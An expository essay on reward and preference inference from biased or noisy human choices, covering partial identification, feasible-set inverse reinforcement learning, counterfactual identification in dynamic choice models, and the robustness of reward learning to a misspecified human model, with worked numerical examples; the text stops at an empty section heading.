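Economists disagree about what makes a choice an error. Kőszegi and Rabin treat it as a fact about the person. They take beliefs and preferences to be real states of mind, and call a choice mistaken if it doesn't serve the person's preferences. This works well for beliefs about coins and traffic, which an observer can check against outside facts. It works less well for impatience. A person who refuses the third task may know exactly how unpleasant the work is and what the prize is worth, so correcting their beliefs wouldn't tell an observer whether to follow today's choice or yesterday's.

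Another possibility is to let people judge their own choices. In an experiment in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, participants first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke one of their rules. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and showed them where their answers were inconsistent. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the rules.

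These experiments are good evidence that people don't endorse everything they choose. Still, people may revise their choices because pointing out an inconsistency suggests that they ought to remove it. Asking them first which rules they want to follow, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Consistency is also a limited test for error, because the mirror-image person could satisfy every rule, and so could someone who consistently gives too little weight to their old age.

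Bernheim and Rangel have a more basic objection to letting people settle conflicts between their own choices. Asking someone whether to respect today's choice or yesterday's only gives them another choice to make. If they answer in advance, they answer away from the temptation, and the dispute is over whether choices made away from it should take priority. Asking them which answer to respect would require yet another choice, and this could go on forever. The objection is strongest for impatience and weaker when someone discovers that they misread a form, because they now know more and their corrected choice has a better claim to respect.

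Bernheim and Rangel therefore leave it to the analyst to say which choices count and why. Bernheim defends defining welfare by choice, arguing that attempts to infer or measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties. But the analyst's decision can determine the result. Excluding the choice made on the day implies that the person should work on the third task, while excluding the earlier choice implies that they should not. Armstrong and Mindermann would call either exclusion a normative assumption.

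The analyst can at least make the assumption visible by marking doubtful choices as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes when they are included, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest. An assistant could do the same before acting for someone. On task A, working is better by 0.33 on the day and by 1.40 a day earlier, so both choices support helping the person to work. On the third task the two choices conflict, so an assistant that pushed the person either way would be favoring one of the person's own choices over the other.

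## Bounds when only the size of the error is known

An observer who can't tell which of a person's choices are mistakes may still know roughly how large the mistakes are. Suppose studies of similar people suggest that the person deciding whether to work for a prize has a patience factor between 0.5 and 0.9. Their behaviour on task A then implies that the work lowers their reward by between 1.20 and 2.41. The observer reports the whole range, an approach called partial identification.

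The width of the range depends on how much the observer is willing to assume, as in Manski's law of decreasing credibility:

| Assumed patience factor, κ | Cost of working on task A |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.33 to 2.72 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.20 to 2.41 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 1.35 to 1.65 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 1.50 |

Almost anyone would accept the first row, but it does not establish whether the person dislikes the work at all. The last row gives a precise answer that is wrong if κ is really 0.7.

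All four rows assume that the person's bias is a reduced weight on the future. A method from machine learning drops this assumption too, and requires only a limit on how much reward the person loses through errors.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator nearly optimal

The method keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator falls at most ε short of the best policy. Suppose the observer knows that prize A is worth 3, perhaps because it is cash, and that not working and declining the prize are both worth 0. The observer no longer assumes softmax choice or any particular bias, and treats every departure from the best plan as an error. If the work costs 1.5, the best plan is to work and claim the prize, which earns 1.50. The person works 58.2% of the time and then claims 95.3% of the time, which earns 0.79 on average, so they fall short by 0.71. Repeating the calculation for other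 costs gives the range that each limit allows:

| Limit on the shortfall, ε | Costs of working that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.60 to 3.29 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 to 3.72 |
| 0.75 | 1.41 to 4.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.81 to 4.58 |

Limiting the error to 0.5 gives a range of 2.00 to 3.72 for the cost. If the true cost is 1.5, this range excludes it, but nothing about the range shows that the limit is too small. The data rule out a limit only when no cost is consistent with both, which happens for limits below about 0.08.

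The remaining costs cluster around 3 because at that cost it hardly matters whether the person works, so someone who works about half the time makes almost no mistake. A tight limit therefore tends to leave rewards under which the person's choices matter little. A limit on the size of the error also doesn't specify its direction, so every range in the table includes costs at which the person should always work and costs at which they should never work.

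A limit ε on the shortfall does help rule out the negated reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described. As in their regret bound, the shortfalls under a reward and its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. With a cost of 1.5, that gap is 3, and the person falls 0.71 short under the true reward and 2.29 short under its negative. Any limit between those two numbers keeps the true reward and excludes its negative. Both rewards can satisfy the limit only if the gap is at most 2ε.

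### The linear-programming form

In a larger problem, the observer needs a way to search through all the rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues describe each demonstrator by the share of time d(s, a) spent taking action a in state s, with later times discounted. These shares add up to 1, so the demonstrator's average reward is Σ r(s, a) d(s, a). Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s. A reward r keeps the demonstrator within ε of the best policy if and only if there are numbers v(s) that satisfy two conditions:

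v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + β E[v(s′) | s, a] for every state and action

(1 − β) Σ_s p₀(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ ε

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the return of any policy from state s. The left-hand side of the second condition is then at least as large as the true shortfall, so any reward that satisfies both conditions keeps the shortfall within the limit. Conversely, if a reward keeps the shortfall within the limit, setting v to the best policy's values satisfies both conditions, because the left-hand side of the second then equals the shortfall.

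The constraints are linear in the unknowns r and v, so standard linear programming software can find the highest and lowest values that a given reward, or difference between rewards, takes within the set. Each additional demonstrator adds one more inequality of the second kind.

The observer also has to fix the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, dividing every reward by a large enough number would bring any demonstrator within the limit. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

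### From one perfect expert to many imperfect ones

This approach began with a demonstrator who makes no mistakes at all. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues showed that the rewards compatible with a perfect planner are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s, a] − ζ(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state, and ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. The terms in V are the familiar shaping terms. The number ζ(s, a) is how much the expert would lose by taking action a once and then continuing as before. A softmax demonstrator's choice probabilities reveal the corresponding number, −ln π(a | s), but a perfect planner's behaviour gives no clue whether an action they never take is slightly worse or disastrous.

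*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that less skilled demonstrators can supply this information. Its example is a racing team that has data from test drivers and promising young drivers as well as from professionals. Suppose the professional always brakes early at a corner, a test driver always brakes late, and the team knows that the test driver loses at most 0.2 by doing so. Braking late can then be at most 0.2 worse than braking early. In general, each extra driver limits the average of ζ over the actions that driver takes. A driver adds no information if they copy the professional, or if the known limit on their loss is so loose that no behaviour could exceed it.

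Poiani and colleagues still need one optimal expert, which is reasonable to assume for a racing team but not for most human behaviour. Kim and colleagues don't need one. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges their set of candidate rewards, and shrinks it if and only if the new demonstrator's error would exceed the limit under some reward still in the set.

The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check. The set must shrink if the newcomer's limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the newcomer spends on pairs that none of them visited. The reward that assigns 1/n to every pair already visited and 0 to all others was in the set, because the earlier demonstrators are all optimal under it. The newcomer loses α/n under this reward, so a limit below α/n rules it out. If the earlier demonstrators visited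 60 pairs and the newcomer spends 30% of the time elsewhere, a limit below 0.005 is enough. This number is small because the rewards have to add up to 1.

### When the set leads to the right policy

Kim and colleagues measure success by the gap, which is the most that the truly best policy could fall short of optimal under any reward still in the set. If the gap is zero, the truly best policy is optimal under every remaining reward. They prove two upper bounds on the gap, assuming that the declared limits have not excluded a correct reward.

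The first bound is useful when a demonstrator, or a mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost like the best policy. The gap is at most the limit plus the distance between that behaviour and the best policy's. A demonstrator who matches the best policy except for 5% of the time is at a distance of 0.10, because the measure counts both the time missing from the right actions and the time added to the wrong ones. If the limit is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.

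The second bound doesn't require anyone to be close to the best policy, as long as the demonstrators between them expose every seriously wrong reward. Take a wrong reward under which the best policy falls more than δ short, and compare it with some correct reward. For any demonstrator,

shortfall under the wrong reward = the best policy's shortfall under the wrong reward + the change in the best policy's lead over the demonstrator + the demonstrator's shortfall under the correct reward.

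The first term on the right is more than δ. If the change in the lead is positive and the last term is within δ of the demonstrator's limit, the sum exceeds that limit, so the set excludes the wrong reward. If every such reward has some demonstrator that rules it out this way, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stronger version of the condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough for this bound.

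This theorem requires the observer to know the size of the errors quite accurately. A limit that is too low may exclude the correct reward, while one that is more than δ too high no longer rules out the wrong ones. The theorem's conditions also refer to the best policy, which the observer is trying to find, so the observer can't check them from the demonstrations alone.

### Tests against maximum entropy

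The tests mainly compared the feasible-set method with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one softmax reward to everybody's choices. This can fail if, for example, one demonstrator chooses the better of two options 90% of the time while ten others always choose the worse one. If the algorithm assumes the same noise level for everyone, it assigns the worse option a higher reward because that option was chosen about 92% of the time. The feasible-set method can reach a different answer if the observer sets an error limit of 0.1 for the first demonstrator and 1 for the others. On a scale where the options' rewards can differ by at most 1, the ten poor demonstrators' choices then rule out nothing, and the good demonstrator's choices imply that the worse option's reward can exceed the better option's by at most 0.11.

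Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy can still give the wrong answer when it assigns different noise levels to people with different error limits, if there are enough poor demonstrators. The feasible-set method succeeds here, but only because the observer knew which limit applied to which demonstrator. If the observer swapped the limits, the method would put the better option's advantage at 0.1 at most.

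In the first test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version each demonstrator knew a single shortcut, and in the other the first knew one, the second knew two, and so on. They ignored the shortcuts they didn't know. The error is how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
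|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The first two rows are more interesting because none of their demonstrators performed well. Nineteen of the 20 walked past any given shortcut, so pooling their choices made the shortcuts look unattractive. The feasible-set method combined what each of them knew, even though every demonstrator had the same declared limit of 0.1 regardless of skill. The comparison puts maximum entropy at a disadvantage, though, because the softmax model treats mistakes as random, and these demonstrators made systematic mistakes out of ignorance.

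The error measure also doesn't penalise a reward for making wrong behaviour optimal. A constant reward has an error of 0, because every policy is optimal under it. A low error shows that the right behaviour scores well under the learned reward, but a good deal of wrong behaviour might score just as well.

The second test is better in this respect. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required a chain of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the other four. They measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one, where a constant reward would get 0.5. The feasible-set method averaged 0.70, rising from 0.64 with one demonstrator to 0.75 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.32, so it usually scored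 the flawed answer higher. With all five demonstrators, four out of five used any given tool wrongly, and the method learned from the majority. The advantage is clear, but the task is narrow and the demonstrators' faults were artificially neat.

### Where the limit comes from

The observer has to declare ε because the method does not learn it, and in this framework demonstrations can never show that the declared value is too small. In the example with the prize, a very low limit left no possible cost, because the observer already knew that the prize was worth 3. Kim and colleagues assume no such knowledge, so a constant reward is consistent with every limit, even zero, and the set of possible rewards is never empty. An overconfident observer could declare that all the demonstrators were perfect, exclude the true reward and see no contradiction.

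When ε is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it by starting with a generous limit and lowering it gradually while checking performance on separate data. This may work for arithmetic, where a designer can recognise a correct answer. It is much less helpful when the designer is trying to find out what counts as good performance. A shortfall is measured in units of the unknown reward, so it's hard to see how anyone could know that a person's life is within 0.1 of the best available without already knowing a lot about what is good for them.

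The constant reward also causes a practical problem, because a program that picks any member of the set might pick it. Kim and colleagues assume that a baseline policy, such as acting at random, is much worse than the demonstrators, and they choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over it. In the language-model task, the natural baseline is the model before training. The test scores therefore depend on this extra assumption as well as on the limits.

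Comparisons between demonstrators can also exclude constant rewards. If the observer knows that Ann does better than Ben by at least 0.1, and Ben better than Carl by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.3 under every remaining reward. Such comparisons may be easier to obtain than limits, at least when the demonstrators attempt the same task and none is a specialist.

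### Predictions that don't need the reward

Some questions have the same answer under every reward in the set. Suppose an employer pays an immediate bonus worth 0.5 for doing the work in task A. The bonus adds a known amount to the log-odds of working, which are already known, and raises them from 0.33 to 0.83. The person then works 69.6% of the time, whatever their patience or dislike of the work.

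If the employer instead makes the work half as unpleasant, the log-odds of working rise by half of the work's unknown disutility. With κ between 0.5 and 0.9, the person will work between 71.6% and 82.3% of the time.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out in general when such predictions are identified, assuming that the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. The data then determine how much more a person would gain by always taking one action than by always taking another. A payoff change the researcher can specify in advance adds a known amount to this difference, so its effects on behaviour and welfare are identified. A percentage change multiplies payoffs whose level the researcher doesn't know, so its effect is generally not identified.

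Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, and a firm that leaves receives a scrap value for its equipment. Two subsidies, a fixed payment of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost, are worth the same to the firm. A researcher who doesn't know the costs has to make an assumption about them, so they tried two common ones, each of which fits the original behaviour perfectly. The table gives the probability that the firm enters when demand is low, which is 73.0% without a subsidy.

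| Model | Entry cost | Enters with payment of 0.9 | Enters with 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed to be 0 | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost of operating assumed to be 0 | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

If a firm gets nothing when it leaves, entering is less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must be lower to explain why firms enter as often as they do. Here the estimate is negative, so a 10% cut moves it toward zero and raises the cost of entry, as a tax would. The researcher would therefore predict that the subsidy discourages entry.

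The same split appears in real data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues compared two models of how American landowners choose between crops and other uses. One model set certain switching costs to zero, and the other used land resale prices to estimate them. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. When the researchers simulated a higher cost of replanting crops, as a fertiliser tax would cause, the two models predicted responses in opposite directions.

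The effect of removing an option is identified if the remaining options still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The effect of adding an option usually isn't, unless the new option is a mixture of existing ones. Behaviour under new transition probabilities is generally not identified either, but there are exceptions. For instance, a researcher who knows a firm's profits at each level of demand can predict how it would respond to more volatile demand without knowing its entry cost.

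However, a small change in the setup can make an identified effect unidentified. If the bonus of 0.5 came with the prize instead of the work, its effect on working would depend on κ, and the prediction would widen to between 63.9% and 68.2%. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that even a fixed payment can have an unidentified effect when several firms respond to one another, because each firm's best response depends on its rivals' reactions, which depend on payoffs that the data don't identify.

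### Putting bounds on the other predictions

When a prediction isn't identified, a researcher can still calculate the range of values it could take. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) find the highest and lowest values of the prediction across all payoffs that fit the data and the assumptions, so they don't have to choose a single payoff function.

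In one simulation, a government cuts a firm's entry cost by 20%. The true effect is that the firm spends 6.4 percentage points less of its time in the market, because leaving is less risky when it is cheap to return. These are the ranges as the researcher adds assumptions:

| Assumptions | Change in time spent in the market, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Staying out is worth 0, costs aren't negative, and profits before fixed costs are known | −12.4 to 0 |
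| Also, profits rise with demand, and entry costs more than one period's profit but pays off on average | −12.4 to −3.4 |
| Also, the scrap value doesn't depend on demand | −12.4 to −4.2 |

The second row is enough to show that the subsidy reduces the time spent in the market, even though the payoffs remain uncertain. It also rules out a scrap value of zero, which many researchers would have assumed to get a single number. The third assumption adds little here, although it greatly narrows the range of possible payoffs. Researchers can't tell in advance which assumptions will matter for a given question.

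Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined an influential study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. The ranking held when they dropped several of the study's assumptions, but it depended on the assumption that firms get the same scrap value in all conditions when they stop exporting. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting to export could give the best return.

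### Acting on a range

An assistant may have to act before anyone can narrow the range. Suppose the person has committed to task A, and an assistant can do the work for a price in the same units as the reward. At a price of 1, the person gains between 0.20 and 1.41 for any κ between 0.5 and 0.9, so the assistant should do the work whatever the exact cost is within the range.

At a price of 2, the answer is open. The person could lose 0.80 or gain 0.41:

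| Assistant's choice at a price of 2 | Regret if the cost is 1.20 | Regret if the cost is 2.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.80 | 0 |
| Leave it to the person | 0 | 0.41 |

To minimise its largest possible regret, an assistant should leave the work to the person, which risks a regret of 0.41 instead of 0.80. If it can randomise, doing the work 34% of the time limits the expected regret to 0.27 in either case. If the aim is instead to avoid the worst total outcome, the person should pay the assistant to do the work, because that costs them 2 for certain, whereas doing it themselves might cost them 2.41.

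*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses the second kind of rule for decisions such as choosing a medical treatment. It notes that judging each policy by its worst case is always possible, but can be too conservative and may not produce a recommendation, especially when there are many treatments to compare. A further difficulty in the example is that two reasonable measures of the worst case recommend opposite actions. Neither rule uses information about which costs within the range are more likely.

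More evidence would be better than a more elaborate rule. The assistant is worth 2 only if κ is above 0.76, so the observer only needs to find out whether κ is above that threshold. Comparing tasks A and B gave a κ of 0.6, assuming the work in both is equally unpleasant. Even if that assumption is somewhat wrong, the assistant should still leave the work to the person unless the work in A is worse than the work in B by more than 0.28.

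## How wrong the assumed bias can be

An observer who wants a single reward function instead of a range has to assume a particular planner, and real people will differ from it at least slightly. If the observer assumes a patience factor of 0.7 for the person on task A when the true value is 0.6, the inferred cost of working is 1.80 instead of 1.50. This error doesn't harm an assistant that only has to choose a plan, because working and claiming the prize is best at either cost. Other errors about the planner do change the best plan.

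*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless. Let f be the planner the observer assumes, g the person's real planner and r\* the true reward. The observer sees the policy g(r\*) and picks a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r\*). f is robust to g if r̂ is equivalent to r\* for every true reward r\* and every r̂ that fits. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct.

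Two rewards can be called equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, by a weaker standard, if they have the same best policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged.

A wrong assumption about a person's bias is harmless if the person acts just as the assumed planner would with a reward equivalent to the person's true one. For example, assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

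### Errors that the common planners tolerate

An observer who assumes a perfect planner has no margin for error. A perfect planner's policy reveals only which actions are best, so if the real planner produces a different policy, the observer infers different best actions. If writing is best for the student but she rests because she misjudges the deadline, the observer concludes that resting is best.

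The softmax planner does better when its randomness represents error and its Bellman equation keeps the ordinary maximum. Under the weaker standard, it is robust to another planner if and only if that planner gives every action a nonzero probability and always makes the best actions the most likely. The next table applies this test to a person with a patience factor of 0.6 and a true cost of working of 1.5, when the observer wrongly assumes full patience.

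| Value of prize | Work chosen | Best plan at the true cost | Inferred cost | Best plan at the inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.2% | Work | 2.67 | Work |
| 2 | 44.4% | Work | 2.22 | Don't work |
| 1 | 32.9% | Don't work | 1.71 | Don't work |

The inferred cost is wrong for every prize, but the plan is wrong only for the prize worth 2, where the person makes the better choice less than half the time. The theorem requires the right answer for every reward, so impatience does not meet its condition.

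Under the stricter standard, an observer who assumes a softmax planner can be wrong only about the noise level. The true level may depend on the reward function but must be the same in every state. Suppose a fully patient person chooses carefully whether to work for a prize worth 3, at a cost of 1.5, but is twice as erratic in choosing whether to claim it. An observer who assumes the first choice's noise level for both choices infers that the prize is worth 1.5 and the work costs nothing. The observer therefore rates working and then declining the prize as highly as not working, although it loses 1.5.

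The maximum-entropy planner, which uses the soft Bellman equation, also tolerates only a wrong noise level under the stricter standard. It does not even tolerate being mistaken for the other kind of softmax planner, or the reverse. Suppose a fully patient maximum-entropy planner faces task B, and the work costs 1.2. The planner values the later stage at 1.31, so they work 52.8% of the time. An observer who treats the randomness as mistakes values that stage at 1, infers a cost of 0.89, and concludes that working is the best plan. At the true cost, working and claiming the prize loses 0.2 by the observer's own valuation.

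### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability

None of the three planners is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor if the person's actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate explain why with an example that also applies to the student. Suppose she can submit her paper tonight, or show it to a friend first and submit it tomorrow. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, add 95 to the reward for showing the paper to the friend, and subtract 100 from the reward for submitting it afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two changes cancel and she behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.94, they raise the value of showing the friend the paper by 1, which may be enough to change the best choice.

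If the student's factor is 0.94 and the observer assumes 0.95, an assistant can go wrong planning with either number. If it plans with 0.94, the observer may have picked a reward with the extra 95 and −100, which fits the student's behavior equally well at 0.95. If it plans with 0.95, two true rewards that lead the student to behave identically may have different best plans.

Assuming the wrong transition probabilities causes similar trouble. In another of their examples, a person moves around a slippery grid. A step to the right lands on the square straight ahead or on one of the two squares diagonally ahead, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If steps to the left earn the opposite amounts, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. But on dry ground,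 where every step lands straight ahead, the best policy is to go right under the first reward function and left under the second. An observer who wrongly assumes the ground is slippery could therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the assumed and true probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee.

### A distance that tracks regret

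These theorems require the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one. A small error in the planner might still produce only a small error in the reward, but checking this requires a way to measure the distance between two rewards. Straight-line distance is misleading. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three actions are far from rewards of 30, 20 and 10, even though both lead to the same best choices. A tiny reward is also close to its own negative, which reverses the ranking of the actions.

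Skalse and Abate calculate a better distance in three steps:

1. Remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies except scale, by replacing each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and shifts between next states.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale doesn't matter either.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order and 1 for a reward and its negative. Suppose the student can write, read or rest every evening, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. In this case, the first step amounts to subtracting the average. The last column of the table gives the most true reward she could lose per evening by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as her current one.

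| Inferred rewards for writing, reading, resting | Distance | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |

The distance tracks the loss because a policy's total reward is a sum over transitions, each weighted by how often the policy leads to it. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and policies further along it have higher total reward. After the first two steps, the distance depends only on the angle between two such directions. If the angle is small, switching to a policy that is better under one reward can reduce the total under the other only a little. Skalse and Abate prove that the largest loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Any other distance with this property agrees with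 theirs up to constant factors.

Even by this measure, a small error in the planner can be serious. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong at all, no value below 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) can be guaranteed.

Another theorem covers small errors of any kind in the policy, including sampling error. It rules out a useful guarantee for both softmax planners because a reward and its negative lead to almost the same behaviour whenever the person's preferences are weak enough, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example. Setting a minimum size for rewards does not solve this, because a large reward can consist of a tiny preference plus a large shaping term. The minimum would have to apply after removing the shaping, which means assuming that the person is not almost indifferent between all policies.

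### A small error in an unlucky place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask the same question about a reward function with a few unknown numbers, θ. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable under the assumed planner. The paper measures the assumed planner's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the person's choices are under the real planner than under the assumed one.

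The first result is that, for any problem with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed planner, the real planner could differ from the assumed one by as little as you like in every state and still produce a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the real planner's most likely ones, so the error does not come from recording only the person's rarest mistakes.

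In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours numbers near 0 if θ is near 0, and numbers near 1 if θ is near 1. The observer assumes the person chooses by softmax, sees them pick 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person's bias makes a very narrow band of numbers around 1 a billion times more attractive than it should be. The true θ is near 0, so the observer's estimate is off by almost the largest amount possible.

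The quirk has little effect on the planner as a whole because the band is narrow. If the band is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices. The number 1 is a "most likely" action only because the probability per unit of width is highest there. Over thousands of choices, only a few would fall in the band, and the observer's estimate would move back towards 0. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction depends on placing the bias exactly where the data are, and on data that may not represent what the person usually does.

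### When the error stays in proportion

They rule out such cases in their second result by assuming that both planners are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount k everywhere. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it therefore keeps becoming less likely as θ rises further. If D is the divergence between the planners at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2D/k.

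With unlimited data, a short proof needs the condition only for the assumed planner, which the observer can check:

1. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability of the person's choices under the assumed planner. It peaks at the estimate θ̂, so the curvature implies that L(θ̂) − L(θ\*) is at least k/2 times the squared error, where θ\* is the true value.
2. No model can predict choices better on average than the process that produced them, so L(θ̂) is at most the average log-probability under the real planner.
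3. That ceiling exceeds L(θ\*) by exactly D, so k/2 times the squared error is at most D.

Suppose the observer of task A assumes κ = 0.7 when the true value is 0.6, but otherwise knows everything except the cost. If the observer considers only costs at which the assumed planner would work between 10% and 90% of the time, k is 0.09. The divergence for the choice to work is 0.011, so the error in the cost is at most 0.50. The actual error is 0.30. If the observer assumes κ = 0.61 instead, the maximum error falls to 0.05 and the actual error to 0.03.

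The condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who usually goes up could have a θ in either of the first two ranges, and a small error in the planner might move the estimate from one to the other.

There are also upper limits on the divergence D for false beliefs and short-sightedness. These limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a divergence of up to 750 when beliefs are off by 0.01. By comparison, no policy diverges from choosing uniformly at random by more than 1.6. The formula is therefore little use as a guarantee, and evidence that real errors are mild has to come from experiments.

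### Simulated and human errors

The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids. Reaching a distant goal was worth 3, stopping at a nearer place was worth 1, and moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed softmax choice. Hong and colleagues made the demonstrators either underestimate how often moves went wrong or discount the future too heavily, and gradually increased each bias. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the demonstrators' planner and the one the observer assumed, but less than proportionally.

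The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, or had not finished learning to fly. Each estimate used 10,000 observed actions.

For the human test, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a nearly optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

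These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the unknown was a single number with a clear meaning. No shaping term or change of sign could turn one landing position into another. Mixing in the human policy also brings the model closer to people in every respect at once. But a researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another might see less steady progress, because the two can partly cancel each other out.

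### Overrating a person's rationality

The assumed noise level is often wrong because researchers tend to pick a convenient value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues study the rationality coefficient in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. This coefficient multiplies the rewards in the softmax formula. At 0 the person chooses at random, and as it grows, their choices approach perfect. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's rationality harms the inference much more than underestimating it.

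Suppose the student either prefers tea to coffee by 1 or is indifferent, and the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand. She prefers tea and has a coefficient of 1, so she picks it about 73% of the time. The table shows the probability the observer assigns to the preference after 10 choices (7 of them tea) and after 100 choices (73 of them tea).

| Assumed coefficient | After 10 choices | After 100 choices |
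|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 67% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 | 69% | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 42% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Each time she chooses tea, the odds that she prefers it rather than being indifferent can at most double, since an indifferent person would choose it half the time. But a single choice of coffee can reduce those odds without limit, because someone who prefers tea and chooses almost perfectly would almost never pick coffee. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed rationality coefficient rises.

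They also argue that setting the coefficient too low is harmless when the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward makes the choice as probable as any other reward would. This claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula. With the denominator included, a reward that exaggerates the gap between the chosen option and the others makes the choice more probable than the true reward does. Their advice to err on the low side is still reasonable, because a low coefficient makes the observer slower to reach any conclusion, right or wrong.

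In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the reward depended on the colours of squares in a grid, and the algorithm saw only five pieces of feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the simulated people were very erratic, an algorithm that assumed a softmax coefficient of 1 did much worse than one that first estimated the coefficient from 20 answers about known rewards. The second algorithm did about as well as one that knew the true value. Ghosal and colleagues report that estimating the coefficient also helped when people had systematic biases, which the softmax model can't describe, because the algorithm could at least treat those biases as noise.

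This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong noise level is harmless, because that theorem applies when the inferred rewards can shrink or grow to make up for the error. In the tea example, a preference of 0.25 with a coefficient of 4 would fit the student perfectly, but the observer considered only preferences of 0 and 1. An observer who restricts the size of rewards therefore needs a good estimate of the noise level.

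### More data, more confidence

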